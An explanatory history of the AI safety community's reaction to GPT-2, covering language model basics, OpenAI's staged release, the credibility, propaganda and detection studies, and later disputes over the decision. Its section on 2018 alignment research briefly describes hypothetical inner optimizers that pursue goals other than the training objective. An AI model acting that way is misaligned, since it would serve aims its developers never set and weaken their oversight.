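# How the AI safety community reacted to GPT-2 and early transformer language models, 2018–2019

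## Language models and alignment research in 2018

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could write about a page of mostly coherent prose. The announcement set off an argument in the AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, policy staff, forum writers and bloggers who worked on or wrote about risks from advanced AI. Many of them worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2018 much of that work concerned machines that act to reach a goal, and it was not obvious how a text predictor fitted in.

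### Predicting the next word

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. For a text of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Because the formula holds for any text, a program that gives probabilities for the next token can calculate the probability of any passage. It can also write by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

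Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model scores the text "the cat sat down" like this:

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | the | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| the | cat | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| the cat | sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| the cat sat | down | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.001, which is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. For a full page, the product would have hundreds of zeros after the decimal point, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The training loss is the average of the last column, here 6.91 divided by four, or 1.73. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 5.6. This means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among five or six equally likely words. If it had given "cat" a probability of 0.20 instead of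 0.05, the loss would fall to 1.38 and the perplexity to 4.0. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model would reach by giving every correct word a probability of 1.

During training, the computer runs the model over text that people have already written and compares the model's predicted probabilities with the word that came next. It then adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss slightly. The next word in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything and developers can use millions of web pages.

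Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, that learning to predict the next word could teach a model more than good grammar. A system that performs many tasks has to learn the probability of an output given both an input and a task. Ordinary language can put all three into one string, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation. A model that predicts the whole string as well as possible also predicts the French part as well as possible, so in principle the best next-word predictor is also the best translator of such strings. In preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models with direct supervision. Radford and colleagues speculated that the web already contains many such strings by accident,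 and they printed examples from their own data, including a news item that quotes a politician in French and then translates the quotation into English.

### GPT and BERT

The first GPT came out in June 2018. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, addressed the scarcity of text labelled for particular tasks by using unlabelled text, which is abundant. A network was first trained to predict the next word across a large body of text (pre-training), then trained further on a small labelled set for a specific task (fine-tuning). The network was a transformer, a design Google researchers had published in 2017, in which the processing of each word can draw directly on other words in the passage, however far away.

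OpenAI said it trained GPT for one month on eight graphics processors, using a few thousand books, or about 5GB of text. It listed scores on fifteen benchmarks, and GPT beat the previous best on twelve of them. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the score rose from 53.3 to 59.0.

The same announcement also reported that the model could do some tasks before any fine-tuning, a smaller finding that looks more important in hindsight. The researchers added the word "very" to the end of sentences from film reviews and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. This classified about 80% of the sentences correctly. On question answering, the untuned model scored below a simple baseline, but its scores rose steadily as its language modelling improved, and OpenAI concluded that more data and computing power would bring more gains.

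Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Like GPT, it is a transformer that is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, and adapting it to a new task required adding only one output layer (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). GPT predicts each word from the words to its left, whereas BERT was trained to fill in randomly hidden words using the words on both sides. Devlin's slides, also titled *BERT*, illustrate the benefit with the word "bank", which means one thing in "open a bank account" and another in "on the river bank". In the first phrase, "account" settles the meaning but comes after "bank", so a left-to-right model has to process "bank" without it.

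But filling in blanks does not produce the left-to-right chain of probabilities set out above, so BERT is awkward to use for writing. It was excellent at classifying text and picking answers, the tasks that mattered to most language researchers at the time. Outsiders, though, could read GPT-2's samples and judge them for themselves, which they could not do with BERT's leaderboard scores.

Jack Clark, who was later a named author of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, thought BERT was important. In his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2018) wrote that language modelling was entering its "ImageNet-boom era", a reference to the image collection that had helped to start the deep learning boom. But the price of training troubled him. The larger BERT had taken four days to train on 16 of Google's Cloud TPUs (specialised chips, four to a unit), which researchers with little money could not afford,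 and he wondered whether 2018 was the year in which "AI Feudalism" began. He was worried about who controls the technology and did not suggest that the model itself might be dangerous.

### What alignment researchers were working on

The best running record of the field in these years is the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research with commentary. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started it in 2018 and wrote most of it, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. That November, *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) reported the launch of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field. The forum opened with three series of posts, on embedded agency, value learning and iterated amplification. Those subjects cover a good part, though not all, of what people in the field were thinking about.

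Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote the posts on embedded agency. MIRI's speciality was agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means for an agent to reason and choose well. Standard theory places the agent outside its environment, and it fails in odd ways when applied to a real machine, which is part of the world it reasons about. In one of their examples, an agent must choose between $5 and $10. If the agent is in fact going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true in formal logic, because its first half is false. An agent that can reason about its own program may prove this statement and therefore take the $5.

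Shah collated the series on value learning. It began from a common model of the time, in which a superintelligent AI is a utility maximizer, meaning that it chooses actions by how much it expects them to increase a fixed measure of value. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so researchers hoped to infer the measure from human behaviour. Stuart Armstrong explained in his contribution why this is hard. If a person's reward function is R and their way of planning is p, their behaviour is p(R). An observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of p and R could produce. If a man always orders tea, his behaviour fits equally well with liking tea and choosing sensibly, hating tea and choosing as badly as possible, or wanting nothing at all and ordering from habit. A machine that maximized the reward from the wrong pair would do something the man never wanted. Armstrong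 found that preferring the simplest explanation hardly helps to identify the right pair.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. A person answers a hard question by splitting it up and handing the parts to copies of an AI assistant. The developers then train a new assistant to match what the person and the copies managed together, and the cycle repeats. In HCH, Christiano's idealised version, a human answers questions by consulting copies of the same human, who can consult further copies. Debate, a related proposal from OpenAI, has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher David Krueger named debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling (a similar scheme for training on human judgements) as the main advances in safety when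 he reviewed 2018 on a podcast. All three depend on people judging a machine's output, often in words, though none required a language model like GPT.

For experiments, researchers mostly used reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions in an environment, usually a game or a simulation, and learns from a numerical reward. A typical safety question was how to stop an agent from breaking things on the way to its goal. A forum writer called TurnTrout proposed a list of permitted changes, so that the agent could slice a carrot but would lose reward for breaking a vase. Reinforcement learning also produced the progress that impressed people. Sixteen days before the GPT-2 announcement, *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019) led with AlphaStar, a program from the laboratory DeepMind that had beaten professional players at the strategy game StarCraft II.

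The same issue summarised a post by Richard Ngo that separated six arguments for caring about AI safety. The first was the danger of utility maximizers, and the second was that nobody knows how to reliably give a system a chosen goal. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans do not single-mindedly pursue it, and training might likewise produce an inner optimizer, a goal-directed process that aims at something other than the training objective. Shah found all six arguments fairly persuasive and was probably most worried by the first two. Both concern systems with goals, and much of the later dispute about GPT-2 was about whether a next-word predictor could have any.

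GPT and BERT made little impression. Shah, posting as rohinmshah (2018), listed the GPT announcement by title in *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, under "Deep learning", with no summary or opinion. His longest entry that week described an agent that learned to follow instructions about coloured shapes on a five-by-five grid. In October, Shah (2018) did the same with BERT in *Alignment Newsletter #28*, under "Miscellaneous (AI)". He did discuss one language project in full in that issue, a reinforcement learning system that reworded questions until another program answered them better. Shah thought this showed how little the answering program understood, since a good one should do best with the question as asked.

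These two bare titles are limited evidence of how the field saw the papers. Shah listed many papers that way, including plenty on reinforcement learning, and his choices as editor may not reflect what others thought. He had evidently seen both papers in the week or so after they came out, but he did not treat them as news for people working on alignment.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 changed little in the design of GPT. Both are left-to-right transformers, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The parameters went from 117 million to 1.5 billion. The data figure is harder to reproduce, because OpenAI gave sizes of 5GB for GPT and 40GB for GPT-2, which is an eightfold increase.

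Raw collections of web pages contain a great deal of gibberish, so Radford and colleagues relied on people to filter them. They collected pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to in posts with at least 3 "karma", the site's score of approval votes. Removing duplicates left about 8 million documents, which they called WebText. They excluded Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. They trained models in four sizes, which OpenAI first gave as 117M, 345M, 762M and 1.5B parameters, though the first three are more accurately 124M, 355M and 774M. The smallest is the same size as the original GPT, and the second smallest is the same size as the largest BERT.

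The team then tested the models zero-shot, that is, with no training on examples made for the test. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. OpenAI published several of its results next to human scores:

| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 63.24% | 59.23% | over 95% |
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 8.6 | 99 | about 1 to 2 |
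| Winograd Schema Challenge, accuracy | 70.70% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Children's Book Test, named entities | 89.05% | 82.3% | 92% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people can do so only by reading well back. GPT-2 cut the best perplexity from about 100 to about 9, which means it was roughly as unsure of the last word as someone choosing among nine equally likely options instead of a hundred. On its own, GPT-2 had an accuracy of 52.66%, and many of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. The higher reported figure came from adding a filter that rules out very common words. The earlier record of 59.23% also relied on a restriction, which allowed only words from the passage as answers.

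In a Winograd question, the program must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". People had hoped that this would require common sense. But the set has only 273 questions, so a gain of seven percentage points means nineteen more right answers.

On the Children's Book Test, where a model picks a missing word from ten candidates, GPT-2 came within three points of the human score. Size was only part of the reason. Even the smallest model, no bigger than the previous year's GPT, beat the old records on both nouns and names, and the second-largest model did slightly better than the largest on common nouns. The effect of scale was clearer on LAMBADA, where perplexity fell from 35 to 16 to 11 to 8.6 as the models grew.

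GPT-2 failed to set a record on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity of 42 was nearly double the best result. The dataset's sentences are shuffled, which removes the long stretches of context that give the model much of its advantage. Copying from the training data explains little of GPT-2's performance on the other benchmarks. When Radford and colleagues removed every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with WebText, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They also reported that even the largest model still underfitted WebText, meaning that it had not yet learned all it could from the data, and that its predictions were still improving with more training. A reader could infer from this that a larger model would perform better still.

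OpenAI said that getting a good sample from GPT-2 took a few tries, and that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model often did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

Eight months after listing GPT by its title, Shah made GPT-2 the lead item of the Alignment Newsletter. He was surprised that it had taken only one order of magnitude more data and parameters, and he thought the result strongly supported the idea that this kind of training could lead to generally capable AI. In the next issue he commented on the podcast with Krueger, whose list of the advances of 2018 was mostly game-playing programs and robots. Shah said he would probably add language work, "e.g. BERT". He had seen GPT-2 by then, so the remark is weak evidence of what he had thought of BERT in October.

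MIRI (2019) also covered GPT-2, more briefly, in its March 2019 newsletter. It quoted OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model and pointed to the press coverage, which had also discussed MIRI's own policy of keeping some research private. A separate entry covered the month's alignment ideas, including impact regularization (penalising an agent for side effects), HCH, and quantilization (making an agent pick at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one).

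## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, February to November 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four models. It released the other three over the next nine months, each two to three times the size of the one before. OpenAI came to call this a staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and studies the effects between steps. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave the fullest account of what OpenAI did and learned in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so the paper largely gives the company's view of its own decision, though outside researchers wrote two of the studies in it.

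### The four releases

| Date in 2019 | Model published | Published with it | Models still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | Technical paper, code for generating text | 355M, 774M, 1.5B |
| May | 355M | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector | 774M, 1.5B |
| August | 774M | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues, a template agreement for sharing models | 1.5B |
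| 5 November | 1.5B | A stronger detector, an updated report | None |

Withholding a model means withholding its weights, the parameter values after training, since anyone who has them can run the model. In February OpenAI also withheld the training code and the WebText dataset, which would have helped other laboratories build a copy. In May it published part of WebText and a list of the 1,000 websites that supplied the most pages. Solaiman and colleagues' timeline, which runs to November, has no entry for the full dataset or the training code, so the final release seems to have left them out too.

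As part of its May release, OpenAI published about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of model and settings, including the two models it was still withholding. This compromise let researchers study the full GPT-2's output and try to build detectors for it, but not generate new text with the model.

In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to publish the largest model within a few months unless a partner's findings or abuse of the 774M model changed its mind, and neither did. By November other developers had released larger language models, which removed much of the reason for withholding GPT-2's largest version. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field one complete staged release to learn from.

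### Why OpenAI held the model back

In the February announcement OpenAI listed four harmful things that people might do with such a model:

- generate misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- automate abusive or faked posts on social media
- automate spam and phishing, the messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

People could already do all of these by hand, and the worry was that a program would make them easy. In a small demonstration, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write new ones with a chosen star rating and product category. Nothing in the announcement suggests that GPT-2 might pursue its own aims or escape human control, the dangers that most concerned alignment researchers at the time.

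OpenAI also wanted to change how AI researchers publish. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI thought GPT-2 might be an early case of this and expected such concerns to grow. It pointed out that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish risky work, and it hoped GPT-2 would start a similar discussion in AI.

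OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone else more time. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not promise in February to publish the larger models, and it first used the term "staged release" in its May update.

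Journalists often summed this up as a machine "too dangerous to release". The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) still used the phrase on the day the full model came out. OpenAI's February announcement does not contain those words. OpenAI did hold the model back for fear of harm, but the phrase leaves out the company's doubts about its own decision. It can also suggest that the program itself was dangerous, when OpenAI was talking about spammers and propagandists.

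By May OpenAI's reasoning had become more detailed. It judged that the 355M model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest model but much less than the largest, and that many others could already train something equally capable. It also considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how much human help it needed, how soon others might publish a rival, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. By the end of July, a developer had built one such use, a code-completion tool based on GPT-2, and Grammarly, a writing-software company, had published research on using the model to correct grammar.

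Staged release assumes that how people use a small model indicates how they will use a larger one. If only the largest model wrote well enough to interest spammers, nine months without apparent misuse of the smaller ones would reveal little. A developer also cannot take weights back once strangers have downloaded them. The delay was still useful in other ways. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described it as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models.

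### Sharing the larger models with partners

From May, OpenAI let selected outsiders work with the models it had not published. Some partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, and others used a secure interface that returned text. By August, OpenAI had four partner institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

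Solaiman and colleagues printed the main terms of the agreement. A partner could use the model only for approved internal research and could not pass it on. The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and send any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

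These terms gave OpenAI considerable power over research into its own product. There is no sign that it used its veto, and the Middlebury findings were unflattering. But a partner that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it after reporting unwelcome findings.

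Solaiman and colleagues thought that every additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely. Their account mentions no leak of GPT-2, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its maker first let people use it on a hosted service.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested GPT-2's ability to write fake news. In their early experiments they gave it the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it generate the rest, and picked the best results. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. Solaiman and colleagues included results by model size in the November version of the report. The figure was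 about 66% for the 355M model and around 75% for both larger models, which was statistically similar to the result for real articles.

The selection was deliberate, because a propagandist would also discard bad drafts. Solaiman and colleagues describe keeping the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs in one place, and the best two or three of 25 in another. The percentages therefore show what GPT-2 could do when a human chose its best outputs, and they exclude most of what it wrote.

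In October, Kreps and McCain ran a second study without an editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. The researchers then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale.

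Three ratings of 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so the rescaling should amount to subtracting 2. Working backwards gives the average rating per question:

| Model | Mean credibility, 1 to 10 | Average rating per question, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The 355M model did significantly worse than the other two. The gap of 0.19 between the two largest was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. The largest model's advantage was in its best stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

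The written comments help explain why the scores were so close. Many readers could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that it had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. But others explained mistakes away, or trusted the story because it quoted officials or fitted their view of President Trump. Accuracy improved with model size more than clarity or believability did, but believability influenced readers' judgements more. Some readers suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because readers were asked only what they had in mind when they judged the story's credibility.

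OpenAI cited the small gap between the top two models as a reason to publish the largest. This is sensible if the question is how much harm one more release would add, since the 774M model was already public. But the survey found its biggest jump between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI had released the 774M model two months earlier. The survey also covered only one news event, and the published results include no score on the same scale for a human-written article.

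Kreps and McCain approved of the delay. Writing for the Brookings Institution after GPT-3 appeared, they credited OpenAI with taking time to monitor use and prepare safeguards, but they expected the threat to democratic debate to grow as text generators improved.

### Extremist propaganda

The Middlebury team, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, asked whether extremists could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda. They assembled four collections of text: manifestos by white supremacist terrorists, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and works by Marxist-Leninists such as Lenin and Mao. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then prompted it three more times, each time with the last sentence of its previous output. They joined the four outputs into one text and made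 about 50 such texts per model.

No standard measure of ideology exists, so the team compared vocabulary. They looked for words that were common in one model's output and rare in the others', and found that each model's output used the terms of its sources. An algorithm that sorts texts by topic separated the four sets of outputs fairly cleanly. Another algorithm produced recognisable topics for three of the ideologies but not for right-wing extremism.

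The models also made mistakes. The white supremacist version, for example, began one text by attacking Christianity, then went back to attacking Islam. The team traced this to a manifesto whose author had set out arguments against Christianity in order to refute them. GPT-2 had learned the arguments without learning that the author opposed them.

OpenAI concluded from this that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. The study supports that conclusion but does not show that the propaganda would persuade anyone. Word counts cannot measure persuasion, and the team had not yet run its planned survey of readers.

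### Detecting machine-written text

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it out, and the case for withholding the model would be weaker. OpenAI's first detector, published in May, simply compared how often words and pairs of words occurred. When text was sampled from all possible tokens, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for random guessing. When sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens, a common way to avoid nonsense, those figures rose to 97% and 93%.

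The stronger November detector was built on RoBERTa, a network that, like BERT, learns by filling in hidden words. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on 5,000 passages from WebText and 5,000 from GPT-2, and it recognised the largest model's output with about 95% accuracy. It needed roughly 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy, so a short social media post would be harder to classify.

A detector's accuracy depended heavily on the text used to train it. A detector trained on text from the 40-token method scored about 99% on text of the same kind but about 50%, no better than chance, on freely drawn text. Training on text from nucleus sampling, which varies the number of tokens the model can choose from according to how widely its probabilities are spread, gave good results on all three kinds of text. Someone trying to avoid detection could still use another sampling method or fine-tune the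 model. OpenAI also tried using GPT-2 itself as a detector, judging each text by the probability the model assigned to it. This was right 83% to 85% of the time on text from the 40-token method, but accuracy fell to 76% on text from a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. The reason is that most text online comes from people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website receives a million long posts, of which 1,000 are by machines, and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds:

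| Accuracy | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |

At 95% accuracy, nearly everyone the website flagged would be innocent. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an IP address.

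The Middlebury team found a more limited use for an imperfect detector. They tested one from the makers of GROVER, a fake-news generator similar to GPT-2, on text from their fine-tuned models. It missed most of the machine-written text but almost never flagged human writing. They argued that if it flagged even one or two per cent of a group's posts, experts would have reasonable suspicion that the group was using a language model. This is right only if the detector's error rate on human writing is well below one per cent, which their sample was too small to establish.

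People were not much better at identifying machine text. Solaiman and colleagues cited a study in which untrained readers identified it 54% of the time, rising to 72% with a tool that highlighted improbable words. In another, paid online workers did about as well as chance. They had the most trouble with text drawn from a short list of likely tokens, which is the easiest kind for software to detect. A plausible explanation is that such text avoids odd words, which makes it read smoothly but also lets a program detect it by counting how rarely they occur.

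### The search for misuse

OpenAI also looked for people misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential offenders into unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those working for governments. They monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment campaigns.

OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed most of it to the press coverage in February. The people who discussed misuse showed little understanding of machine learning. By November some had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no one write code to do so. It concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was less immediate than it had thought.

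Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by well-funded groups such as governments and sophisticated criminals, which do not plan on public forums. They added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not say which ones or why. Almost all of the evidence from OpenAI's monitoring concerns the smaller models, because OpenAI gathered it before publishing the full GPT-2.

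The February announcement also raised concerns about bias. The team gave GPT-2 short openings, collected at least 100 continuations of each and counted the results. GPT-2 usually described a "criminal" as male, for example, and tended to connect "God" with Christianity. The two largest models showed no statistically significant difference in gender, race or religious bias, so these tests gave no new reason to hold back the largest.

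### Later views of the release

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, returned to it five years later, when he was working at Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, concluded that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later than he had expected and with much better systems. The effects had also been smaller so far. The most disruptive use of language models was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-quality text to make money.

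Clark thought that he and his colleagues had gone wrong by imagining what an evil version of OpenAI would do. Few organisations had that much skill, and abuse could not become widespread until anyone could use the technology through a simple website. He also regretted how little evidence they had offered. They had some research on fake news but no experiment to support the claim about impersonation.

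He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had even been counterproductive, because it made people want to build their own versions and prove OpenAI wrong. One group that replicated the model published it partly to show that replication was possible. But large companies had other reasons to build language models, and NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019. Nobody can know how many copies there would have been if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-2.

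Clark's strongest argument is that training a model like GPT-2 soon became much cheaper. To be cautious, he doubled an estimate of the 2019 training cost from $50,000 to $100,000. On the same cautious basis, he put the 2024 cost at $500, which is 200 times less. No release policy could have kept such a model scarce for long. This is a good objection to anyone who hoped to prevent its spread, but OpenAI had said from the start that it was only buying time. Clark still fully supported only one recommendation from 2019, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

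In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers cannot learn much about the dangerous system from the harmless ones before it, and can only practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach to GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards.

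Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later became OpenAI's head of policy research before leaving the company, disagreed publicly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quoted his posts on X. Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, and that none of the decision rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

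The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated reasons were about fake news and spam, and it never mentioned a sudden jump to AGI. In May it said staged release was meant to give people time to study each model and evaluate the effects, which is close to its later definition of iterative deployment. Clark also recalled that he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2 and saw the successors they could build simply by making it larger, so they were expecting steady progress.

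OpenAI's version has some basis, though. The company treated GPT-2 partly as practice, since it wanted researchers to work out rules for publishing before they urgently needed them. Brundage's description also fits the months from May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had not committed to any further releases. And iterative deployment later came to mean learning from how the public uses a company's best system, whereas in 2019 OpenAI kept its best system from the public until the final release.

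Brundage was more concerned about how OpenAI might use the history than about the history itself. He thought the company was making caution look alarmist, so that people who raised concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi worried that people would remember only that OpenAI had looked silly and never work out exactly why the decision was a mistake. The passage on GPT-2 exists in two versions. In the one thezvi quoted, OpenAI "didn't release the model". The other more accurately adds "initially".

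## The dispute over withholding GPT-2, and Connor Leahy's replication

Machine-learning researchers usually put their code and trained models online when they publish a paper, so that others can check the results and build on them. In his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, Toby Shevlane wrote that AI systems therefore spread with a kind of "diplomatic immunity". Researchers treat a new system mainly as scientific knowledge, although anyone who downloads it can also use it as a tool.

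OpenAI broke with this custom when it withheld GPT-2. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described the decision as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. Many researchers objected, arguing that GPT-2 was nothing special, OpenAI wanted publicity, closed models hurt academics, and anyone determined enough could build a copy.

### Whether GPT-2 was anything special

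Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, made the first objection on his blog within days. Several laboratories had spent the previous year training ever larger language models, and he saw GPT-2 as one more step in the same direction. He thought it was good work, but he would have expected the same within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. He agreed that programs for faking realistic text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he was puzzled that OpenAI acted as if its model were different from everyone else's.

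OpenAI had not claimed a new method. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) argued that the academics had missed the point. Jeremy Howard had helped develop the techniques behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time, with little effect. He wrote that academic journals and conferences reward new techniques, but other people care about what a technology can do, and that every layperson he had talked to about GPT-2 was amazed. He added that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all.

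Ryan Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, was also amazed, despite his experience in the field. He was a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017 and had built programs that generated dialogue. In late 2016 he had searched through their output for a single sentence that sounded plausible. When he read a GPT-2 news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, he doubted that a colleague shown it a day earlier would have believed a machine had written it.

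Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, was less impressed by the same story. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Zhang (2019) pointed out that the unicorns had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. The prompt described a new discovery, but the model's third sentence dated it back almost two centuries. Zhang also thought the absurd prompt helped GPT-2, because readers are less likely to notice nonsense in a story about talking unicorns. He judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. After Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong page of samples, Zhang acknowledged in a correction that the raw output was much closer in quality to the selected stories than he had first written.

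The Cornell survey later provided evidence against Zhang on this point, finding that readers rated hand-picked GPT-2 news stories almost as credible as real ones. Inconsistencies that are obvious to a researcher looking for them may not bother someone skimming the news.

Lipton's objection is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the model being bad. If many laboratories could soon build the same model, OpenAI would achieve little by withholding its own. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had addressed this by saying it only wanted to buy time, Lipton replied that trying to address an objection is different from convincingly answering it. He was about half right. By August OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the skill was common. But none had published a full-size model, whereas Lipton had assumed that laboratories able to build one would also release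 it.

### Whether OpenAI wanted publicity

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet. The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), a repost of an article from the news site The Verge, recorded the remark. According to Lipton, she accused OpenAI of using the claim of danger as clickbait.

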